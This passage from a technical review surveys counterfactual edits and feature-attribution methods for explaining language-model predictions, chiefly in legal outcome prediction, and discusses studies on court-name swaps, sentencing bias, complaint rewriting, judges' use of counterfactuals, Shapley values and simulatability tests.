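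A separate score counts only answers that exactly match the new list of articles. GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 and LexGuard 0.77. In LexGuard, GPT-5.2 generates arguments for the prosecution and the defence, and a logic program then checks each proposed article against a formal version of the statute. LexGuard's score for articles defining particular crimes was 81% when the edit changed the defendant's conduct but 51% when it changed his state of mind or role, although there were only 24 cases of the second type.

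### Replacing the name of the lower court

In the Swiss study, a model has to predict whether the Federal Supreme Court will approve or dismiss an appeal against a lower court's decision. Santosh and colleagues replaced the lower court's name with the names of other lower courts, which should make no difference to the prediction. This gave more than 1,000 edited cases in German, French and Italian. The name takes up about seven words in a text of 350.

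The new name changed the models' confidence by an average of 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the model, the language and the direction of the shift. It also flipped some predictions. The table compares models trained on one language with a model trained on all three.

| Language | Training | Prediction score (F1) | Flips to dismissal | Flips to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | One language | 69.1 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
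| German | All three | 68.7 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| French | One language | 71.8 | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| French | All three | 70.8 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Italian | One language | 67.8 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Italian | All three | 70.6 | 4.9% | 4.2% |

Each flip is an unusually clear counterfactual explanation of one prediction because only the court's name changed. For Italian, training on all three languages improved the predictions but also made the model much more sensitive to the court's name, so a more accurate model does not necessarily base its predictions on better reasons.

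However, replacing the court can make the text inconsistent. A court in Zurich is out of place in a text that otherwise describes a dispute in Geneva, and a specialised court may not hear that kind of case at all. Some flipped predictions could come from this mismatch rather than from a prejudice about a particular court. Replacing each court only with others of the same type, and updating the place names to match, would reduce this problem.

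### Removing passages from Swiss cases

Santosh and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on the facts that lawyers considered important, as other researchers had done for the European Court of Human Rights. Two law students and a lawyer read 108 cases and marked the passages that supported or opposed the court's decision. The researchers then removed one to four sentences at a time from the test cases. If a model's confidence in its prediction fell, they counted the removed sentences as supporting the prediction, and if it rose, as opposing it.

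Agreement with the experts was poor. For passages that supported the decision, the best F1 scores were 49% in French, 27% in German and 20% in Italian. For passages that opposed it, no model reached 4% in any language.

The scoring may understate how well the models perform. Most of the removed passages were neutral, but removing a neutral passage nearly always shifts the confidence slightly, and the method then counts the passage as supporting or opposing. Random guessing between "supports" and "opposes" would score about 44% on supporting passages in French, 16% in German and 4% in Italian. Opposing passages were so rare that guessing would score only about 3% on them in German. The best models therefore did somewhat better than chance at finding support in German and Italian, only slightly better in French, and hardly better at finding opposition in any language. Counting very small shifts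 in confidence as neutral would make the test fairer.

### Changing the people and the procedure

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested large language models with many more irrelevant edits. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and varied 65 attributes with 161 possible values in total, producing 177,100 versions. Some attributes describe the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity and wealth. Others concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each attribute, they found the sentence that states it, or added the information if court records normally omit it, and then changed only the value.

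An attribute can be irrelevant to one crime and essential to another. A defendant's job shouldn't affect his sentence for most crimes, but it can matter if he took bribes as an official. The researchers therefore left out crimes for which the law takes the attribute into account.

Changing an irrelevant attribute altered the models' answers in between 15% and 18% of cases (the paper gives both figures for the average). Some of this may be noise, since a language model can answer the same question differently even on its most predictable setting. To look for changes in a consistent direction, Hu and colleagues fitted a formula to the predicted prison terms:

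ln(months + 1) = case effect + α · (attribute changed) + error

The case effect absorbs everything that stays the same between versions of a case, so α is estimated by comparing versions of the same case. If α were 0.05 for a rural home address, for example, the model would give rural defendants sentences about 5% longer for the same facts.

With 96 such comparisons for each model and a significance threshold of 0.1, about ten should look significant by chance. Hu and colleagues calculated how likely each model's count of significant results would be by chance alone, and concluded that 14 of 15 models were biased. The calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, but they share many cases, so it may overstate the certainty for models with only slightly more significant results than expected.

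Many of the biases resembled those that other studies have found in real courts. When a defendant's sex affected the predicted sentence, women generally received shorter sentences, and when household registration affected it, rural defendants tended to receive longer ones. Models whose predictions were closer to the real sentences also tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits along with the law. No model came close to the real sentences, and the average error was more than five years. Newer and larger models were not noticeably fairer.

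The level of the court was among the attributes with the most bias, but whether this result shows unfair bias is debatable. Higher courts usually try more serious crimes, so a model could reasonably use the court's level as a hint about how serious the case is, especially if the facts leave this unclear. A model should still base the sentence on the facts, but relying on the court's level is a different fault from treating rich and poor defendants differently.

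### Expert opinions, slanted accounts and translations

*AFL-Law* (2026) applies irrelevant edits to 100 cases from the Supreme Court of India. One edit adds an expert's view that favours one side but has no legal weight. This edit changed Grok 4-3's verdict in 37% of cases and Llama 4's in 33%.

Describing the case in terms favourable to one side had a much larger effect, changing the verdict in 71% of cases for GPT-5.4 and in every case for Grok 4-20-R. Longer reasoning did not appear to help GPT-5.4, whose rate rose to 76%, though a difference of five cases in 100 could easily be chance. Verdicts were more stable when the researchers translated the cases into Hindi, Chinese and Spanish.

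When a model's prediction flips, the flip explains more if the edit added one opinion than if it slanted the account, because slanting changes wording throughout the case. A slanted account may also give more prominence to facts that matter, which makes it hard to tell whether the edit is material or irrelevant.

### Rewriting complaints until a classifier accepts them

Some researchers rewrite legal texts to help the person who wrote them. *Refining Financial Consumer Complaints through Multi-Scale Model Interaction* (Chen, Yen and Chen, 2025) presents FinDR, a dataset of 13,132 disputes between consumers and financial companies from Taiwan's financial ombudsman. Each complaint has a label showing whether officials found it reasonable. The texts average 598 words, compared with 234 for IMDb film reviews and 37 for AG News articles. Chen and colleagues argue that changing such a text takes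 new sentences or paragraphs rather than new words.

BERT first learns to predict the officials' decisions, reaching 80.5% accuracy. A language model then rewrites an "unreasonable" complaint in more formal and persuasive language. If BERT still predicts "unreasonable", the language model rewrites the complaint again, much as in iFlip's loop.

| Language model | Accepted after one attempt | Accepted with feedback from BERT |
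|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 13.1% | 26.1% |

Feedback helped every model, but about three quarters of the complaints never passed. iFlip did much better on news articles. One likely reason is length. Another is that the language model was supposed to keep the facts of the dispute, whereas iFlip was free to turn a business story into a sports story.

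The rewriting was meant to improve the complaints, but as a by-product, an accepted version could also help explain BERT's decisions. If a complaint fails because the insurance policy excludes the claim, more formal writing shouldn't change the decision. If BERT accepts the new version, either BERT is responding to style or the language model has added or altered facts. The similarity scores, all above 0.94, don't show which happened, because a single invented sentence would hardly change the overall meaning of a 600-word text. Chen and colleagues also used the same classifier to guide the rewriting and to measure its success, so officials might well reject a complaint that BERT accepts.

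### How judges responded to counterfactuals

The intended users of a counterfactual explanation may not find it useful. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight US state judges as they decided whether to release fictional defendants before trial. The judges worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates the risk of a missed hearing or a new arrest from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The formula's input is a short table of facts rather than a text.

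For each defendant, the judges saw the formula's recommendation and made a decision. They then saw counterfactuals, for example that the recommendation would have been less restrictive if the defendant had missed one fewer hearing, and could change their decision.

At first, the judges thought the defendant's record had really changed. Lists with changes in both directions confused them, and one asked about the defendant, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Yacoby and colleagues gave the last four judges more training, including ways to use the counterfactuals, but these judges reacted the same way.

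The researchers suggest that the judges' legal training was part of the problem. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, such as whether the victim would still have been hurt, but not what they would decide if he had a different criminal record. The counterfactuals described how the formula behaved, and only one judge said they might use them that way, to find out why a single change had moved the recommendation by several steps.

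Eight judges is a small sample, and several gave the formula's scores little weight to begin with, so they had little reason to care how it worked. The judges' first mistake could be more dangerous with text, however, because a generated version of a case, with its invented knife attack or earlier conviction, looks like a real record. Anyone who shows one to a judge should put it next to the original, mark the changes and state clearly that the invented events never happened.

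## Comparison with feature attribution

Earlier sections described feature attribution mainly as a way to choose which words to mask, but people also use the scores as explanations. Scores and edits explain different things about a prediction, so they can highlight different words without either being wrong.

### What the scores measure

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, which MiCE uses to choose which words to change. It measures how the prediction responds to very small changes in the numbers that represent a word, but replacing a word usually changes those numbers a lot. The gradient can also be close to zero for a word that decided the prediction, because small changes to any word barely affect the output when the model is almost certain.

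Integrated gradients reduce this second problem. The method starts from a baseline with no information in it, such as a row of padding tokens, moves in small steps towards the real text and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the text as numbers, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), so each score is a word's share of the difference between the model's output for this text and its output for a blank one. A different baseline can give different shares.

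LIME makes many copies of the text, deletes random words from each, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model that predicts these outputs by giving each word a weight, and copies closer to the original text count more in the fit. A word's score is its weight in the simple model, which may match the real model poorly.

To calculate Shapley values, one adds the words to an empty text one at a time and records how much each word changes the output. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Ten words have about 3.6 million orders, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the average. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one.

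Like counterfactual generators, LIME and SHAP run the model on altered texts. But they average over many texts, most of which are not sentences, and the result doesn't identify a specific text that would get a different label.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose two imaginary classifiers respond only to the words "gripping" and "superb". The either-word model outputs 1 (positive) if at least one of the words is present, and the both-words model outputs 1 only if both are. Otherwise, they output 0 (negative). Both models label the review "The plot was gripping and the acting was superb" positive.

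The two words can be added in either order. In the either-word model, the first word added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the both-words model, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output to 1. In both models, each word contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is ½.

To compute gradients, we need smooth versions of the models, so we use a + b − ab for the either-word model and ab for the both-words model, where a and b run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present). The table gives the score each method assigns to each word.

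| Method | Either-word model | Both-words model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the review itself | 0 | 1 |
| Hiding one word at a time | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| LIME, all copies counting equally | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Smallest edit that flips the label | Replace both words | Replace either word |

The smallest edit that changes the prediction differs between the two models. Changing "superb" to "competent" is enough to make the both-words model predict negative, while the either-word model predicts negative only if "gripping" is replaced too. These edits show how easily each prediction could change, which scores of ½ and ½ don't.

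Gradients also separate the two models, and so does hiding one piece of text at a time, as the Swiss court study does and LERG does for dialogue. But these scores are misleading in another way. In the either-word model, they give both words 0, although removing both would make the review negative. In the both-words model, they give each word full credit, for a total of 2 when the output is only 1. Whether LIME separates the models can depend on a setting that readers of the scores may never see. If it counts only the original and the copies with one word missing, it gives each word 0 in the either-word model and 1 in the both-words model.

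### What an edit leaves out

An edit shows one way to change the model's prediction. For the both-words model, a generator might return only the change from "superb" to "competent". A reader could easily conclude that the praise for the plot had no effect, even though replacing "gripping" would also have changed the prediction.

The gap grows with the number of cues. Suppose a classifier predicts positive if a review contains at least six of ten words of praise. For a review that contains all ten, the smallest flipping edit removes five of them, which can be done in 252 ways. Each of these edits is correct but leaves out half the words that the model uses. The Shapley value of each of the ten words is 0.1, which describes the model's use of the review much better. Asking a generator for several different edits would help, but readers won't go through all 252.

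An edit also doesn't show how much the unchanged words contributed to the prediction. In the first section's example, changing "dull" to "slow" made a toy classifier's prediction positive, but that edit doesn't show that "superb" was contributing +1.5 or that "the" was contributing nothing. For a long text in which many details each matter a little, such as a court record, a set of attribution scores may be a more useful summary.

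Counterfactuals and feature attributions can be more informative together. When there are only two cue words, equal Shapley values mean that the model gives the same output with either word alone. So someone who knows that the scores are equal and that replacing "superb" flips the prediction can work out that replacing "gripping" would flip it too.

### Building each from the other

*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches, using a kind of highlighting called a rationale. Its classifier has two parts. The first reads the whole text and picks out a limited share of the words as the rationale, and the second predicts the label from those words alone.

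CREST masks the rationale, and a T5 editor trained much like the one in MiCE fills the gaps to fit a new label. This avoids MiCE's search over how much to mask. The table shows results for film reviews. Lower edit distance and perplexity are better.

| Source of the edits | Suit the new label | Edit distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 0.14 | 73 |
| MiCE, with its search | 72% | 0.20 | 77 |
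| MiCE, half the text masked | 83% | 0.65 | 90 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 76% | 0.33 | 67 |
| CREST, half the text masked | 93% | 0.66 | 51 |

A separate RoBERTa classifier decided whether each text suited its new label, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the edits explain a particular model. At 50%, CREST's texts suit the new label as often as people's do, but CREST rewrites most of the review, while people needed less than a quarter as much editing.

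The system also works in the other direction, using edits to improve the highlighting. Treviso and colleagues trained a new classifier on original texts and their edited versions together. The training penalised it if the words it highlighted in an edited text differed from the words that the editor had inserted or replaced. They then tested the highlighting with edits:

score = (1/N) Σ 1[C(xₙ) ≠ C(G(xₙ, zₙ))]

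C is the classifier, zₙ is its rationale for text xₙ, and G is the editor, which rewrites only the words in the rationale. The score is the share of texts where the edit changes the classifier's prediction. It rose from 81% to 86% on film reviews but only from 70.0% to 70.7% on natural language inference. The rationales also matched slightly better with the words that people had highlighted. Some of the gain on film reviews may come from training the classifier on texts in the editor's style.

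In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues at American Express (2025) tried something similar with prompts alone. They wanted to find which words drive a language model's decisions with fewer calls to the model than SHAP and LIME, which can need hundreds for each text. Their simplest prompt asks the model for a label and the most important words. In the "parallel" version, the model first writes a counterfactual. If the counterfactual changes its answer, the model compares the two texts before naming the important words in the original. In the "sequential" version, the model names the words first and may revise its list after comparing the original with the counterfactual.

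To score a list of words, the researchers masked those words, had the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and checked whether the model's label changed. They used Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on 100 reviews from each of three collections. The parallel version scored 0 to 8 percentage points higher than the simple prompt, and about 2 points higher on average. The sequential version scored anywhere from 8 points lower to 8 points higher than the simple prompt.

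With 100 reviews, an average gain of 2 points is weak evidence that the counterfactuals helped. The prompts printed for one collection also differ in another way, since only the parallel version tells the model to leave out very common words. This could matter, because in the researchers' own example, "This item is neither affordable, nor of good quality" becomes positive when "neither" and "nor" change to "both" and "and", which are words the instruction might exclude. A comparison with randomly chosen words would also have helped, because random words had done about as well as attribution when iFlip used them as feedback.

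### Attribution and lawyers' reasons

Court judgments give reasons, so researchers can compare the passages a model relies on with those that mattered to the court. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) made this comparison in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights, Legal-BERT predicted whether the applicant had claimed a violation and, if so, whether the court had found one.

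One study compared integrated gradients with a contrastive method, which explains why the model chose one label and not another. The contrastive method isolates the part of the model's internal vector that separates the two labels, then measures how masking each paragraph affects that part. A counterfactual explanation answers the same question, but the contrastive method doesn't generate a new text.

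Neither method's ranking of the paragraphs was closely related to the court's reasons. The correlations with the paragraphs cited in the rulings were between 0.003 and 0.094 in size, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. In a dispute over access to a child, the model correctly predicted that the court would reject a claim of an unfair trial. The contrastive method's top-ranked paragraph described the applicant's failure to submit the required documents, which supports that outcome. The second-ranked paragraph described another person's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which arguably supports the opposite outcome.

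Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions have little basis in legal reasoning. That is plausible, but the low correlations could be due to flaws in either the model or the explanations. The model also recognised only 10% of the claims that the court had considered and rejected. Separating the two possible causes requires testing whether the model depends on the passages that a method highlights.

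In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) ran two tests of this kind. Sufficiency is high if the model keeps its prediction when given only the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence when those words are removed. The toy models show why both tests are necessary. For the either-word model, "gripping" is sufficient by itself, but removing it doesn't change the prediction. Removing it does flip the both-words model's prediction, even though the word isn't sufficient by itself.

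The table shows some of the results, adjusted so that a fully masked text serves as the baseline.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Integrated gradients and LIME did little or no better than highlighting random words. ISR tries several scoring methods on each text and keeps the highlights whose removal changes the prediction most. MaRC adjusts its highlights directly until they are short, sufficient and comprehensive, so its high scores come partly from optimising for the qualities that the tests measure. ISR ranked above MaRC on a third test, which retrains the model after removing the highlighted words.

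A legal expert then read only the highlighted passages from ten cases in which the court had found a violation, and judged whether they supported that finding and whether they were enough to reach it. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "on appeal . 15 . on 13". Another lawyer picked passages from the same cases by hand, choosing whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches. These selections were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183) and far more often sufficient.

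MaRC's highlights did well on tests of what the model uses but badly with the expert who had to interpret them. If the model does react to broken phrases, a faithful method should report them, and the expert's complaint applies to the model rather than to MaRC. But this is hard to judge from highlights, because a fragment loses its meaning without its sentence. A counterfactual edit keeps the sentences whole, so a lawyer could at least read both versions and see what changed.

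### Interactions between phrases

Some attribution methods also score combinations of words, which solves the problem with the two toy models. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, choose ten phrases in a legal case and run a language model on versions of the case with different phrases masked. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such versions. They then describe the outputs as a sum of two kinds of effect. An AND effect counts only if all the phrases in a group are present, and an OR effect counts if at least one of them is. For two phrases, the AND effect is:

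I(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

Here v is the model's output when only the listed phrases are visible. The both-words model gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, a single AND effect. The either-word model has a single OR effect of the same size. Many mixtures of AND and OR effects fit the same outputs, so the method searches for the one with the smallest total strength.

In one case with two defendants, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, a language model trained on legal texts, correctly gave "assault" as the judgment for Andy. The phrases "slightly injured" and "bit" raised its score for that answer by 0.47 and 0.33. "With a shovel" raised it by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04, although both describe what Bob did.

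Lawyers and volunteers marked which phrases should count towards each judgment. By their standard, only 41.5% of the total strength of the effects in Andy's case was reliable. Across four models and five collections of cases, more than half of the total strength was unreliable. These totals overstate how much the unreliable effects influenced the answers, because they ignore signs. Two unreliable effects of +1 and −1 count as 2, although they cancel out. Roughly 60% of the effects cancelled out in this way.

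In a robbery case from the same study, more than 80% of the strength was reliable, yet changing the victim's job from judge to volunteer changed SaulLM's answer from "robbery" to "not mentioned". Changing the job to programmer also changed the answer, but changing it to lawyer or police officer did not. Small unreliable effects are enough to decide a case that lies close to the decision boundary. Swapping one phrase reveals this sensitivity, which the share of reliable strength can hide.

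### Predicting the model on new inputs

Scores, edits and explanations in prose look so different that it is hard to rate them on one scale. One solution is to ask whether an explanation helps its reader predict what the model will do with a new input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. (The CREST score described above has almost the same name in its paper, but it involves no reader.)

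Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins as well. The researchers measured precision, the share of such expectations that match the model's real answers:

precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = f(x′)]

C* is the set of new questions the explanation is relevant to, h(x′) is the answer the reader expects, and f(x′) is the model's answer. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions in C* differ more from one another.

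On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. How convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02). These models are old, but the near-zero correlation is a good reason not to judge any kind of explanation by how convincing readers find it.

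In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to variations on a question, both with and without the model's explanation. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

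People's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was changed. Without an explanation, they were right 82% of the time when only a word such as "all" or "some" changed, but 36% when the new question overturned an assumption in the old one. AI judges gained much more from the explanations than people did, by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But they agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are an imperfect substitute for people. An AI judge might also predict the answer without using the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines.

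Both studies tested explanations in prose, but the same test also works for attribution. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts attribution scores into words and compares them with explanations that the model writes itself. The predictor guesses the model's answer to a new question about the same passage, first without an explanation and then with one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares types of attribution by adding the highest-scoring parts to a second model's input and measuring how much better it predicts the first model.

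Karvonen and colleagues used the test on tools that read a model's internal numbers. They took the questions from CHIVE, the program that produced the prompt edits in their training experiments. In one CHIVE case, a model asked for a light comedy wrote a story of psychological decline, but stopped doing so when "I'm hooked on being accepted" was changed to "I love being accepted". An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as making a difference if the rate of the behaviour changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if the rate changed by 15 or less.

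Some agents could also use one of three tools. The first answers questions about the internal numbers, the second describes them in prose, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. None of the tools improved any of the three AI systems' predictions for either of the two main models tested. The tools usually picked up both the subject of the edit and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The prose descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

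CHIVE did not test word scores, and its rules would exclude most of the methods compared here. The agents could not run the model on altered prompts, because that would reveal the outcome they had to predict. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all require running the model on altered inputs, so only gradient-based scores could be used. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the model can simply test the edit.

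The Polyjuice test described earlier comes closer to a direct comparison, because participants could learn from both SHAP scores and their own edits. But Wu and colleagues deliberately tested them on edits where the model's response didn't fit the scores, so the participants' many mistakes show that the scores can mislead, not how often they do.

The choice of test texts would affect any such comparison. Suppose one group of readers gets the scores for the ten-cue classifier and another gets a single edit that removes five of the words. The second group should do better on questions about reviews that lack those five words, since it has seen the prediction flip on one such review. But it would have to guess which of the other five words the model uses, while the first group could read the answer from the scores. A fair test would therefore need texts chosen without regard to either kind of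 explanation, such as new reviews from the same website.
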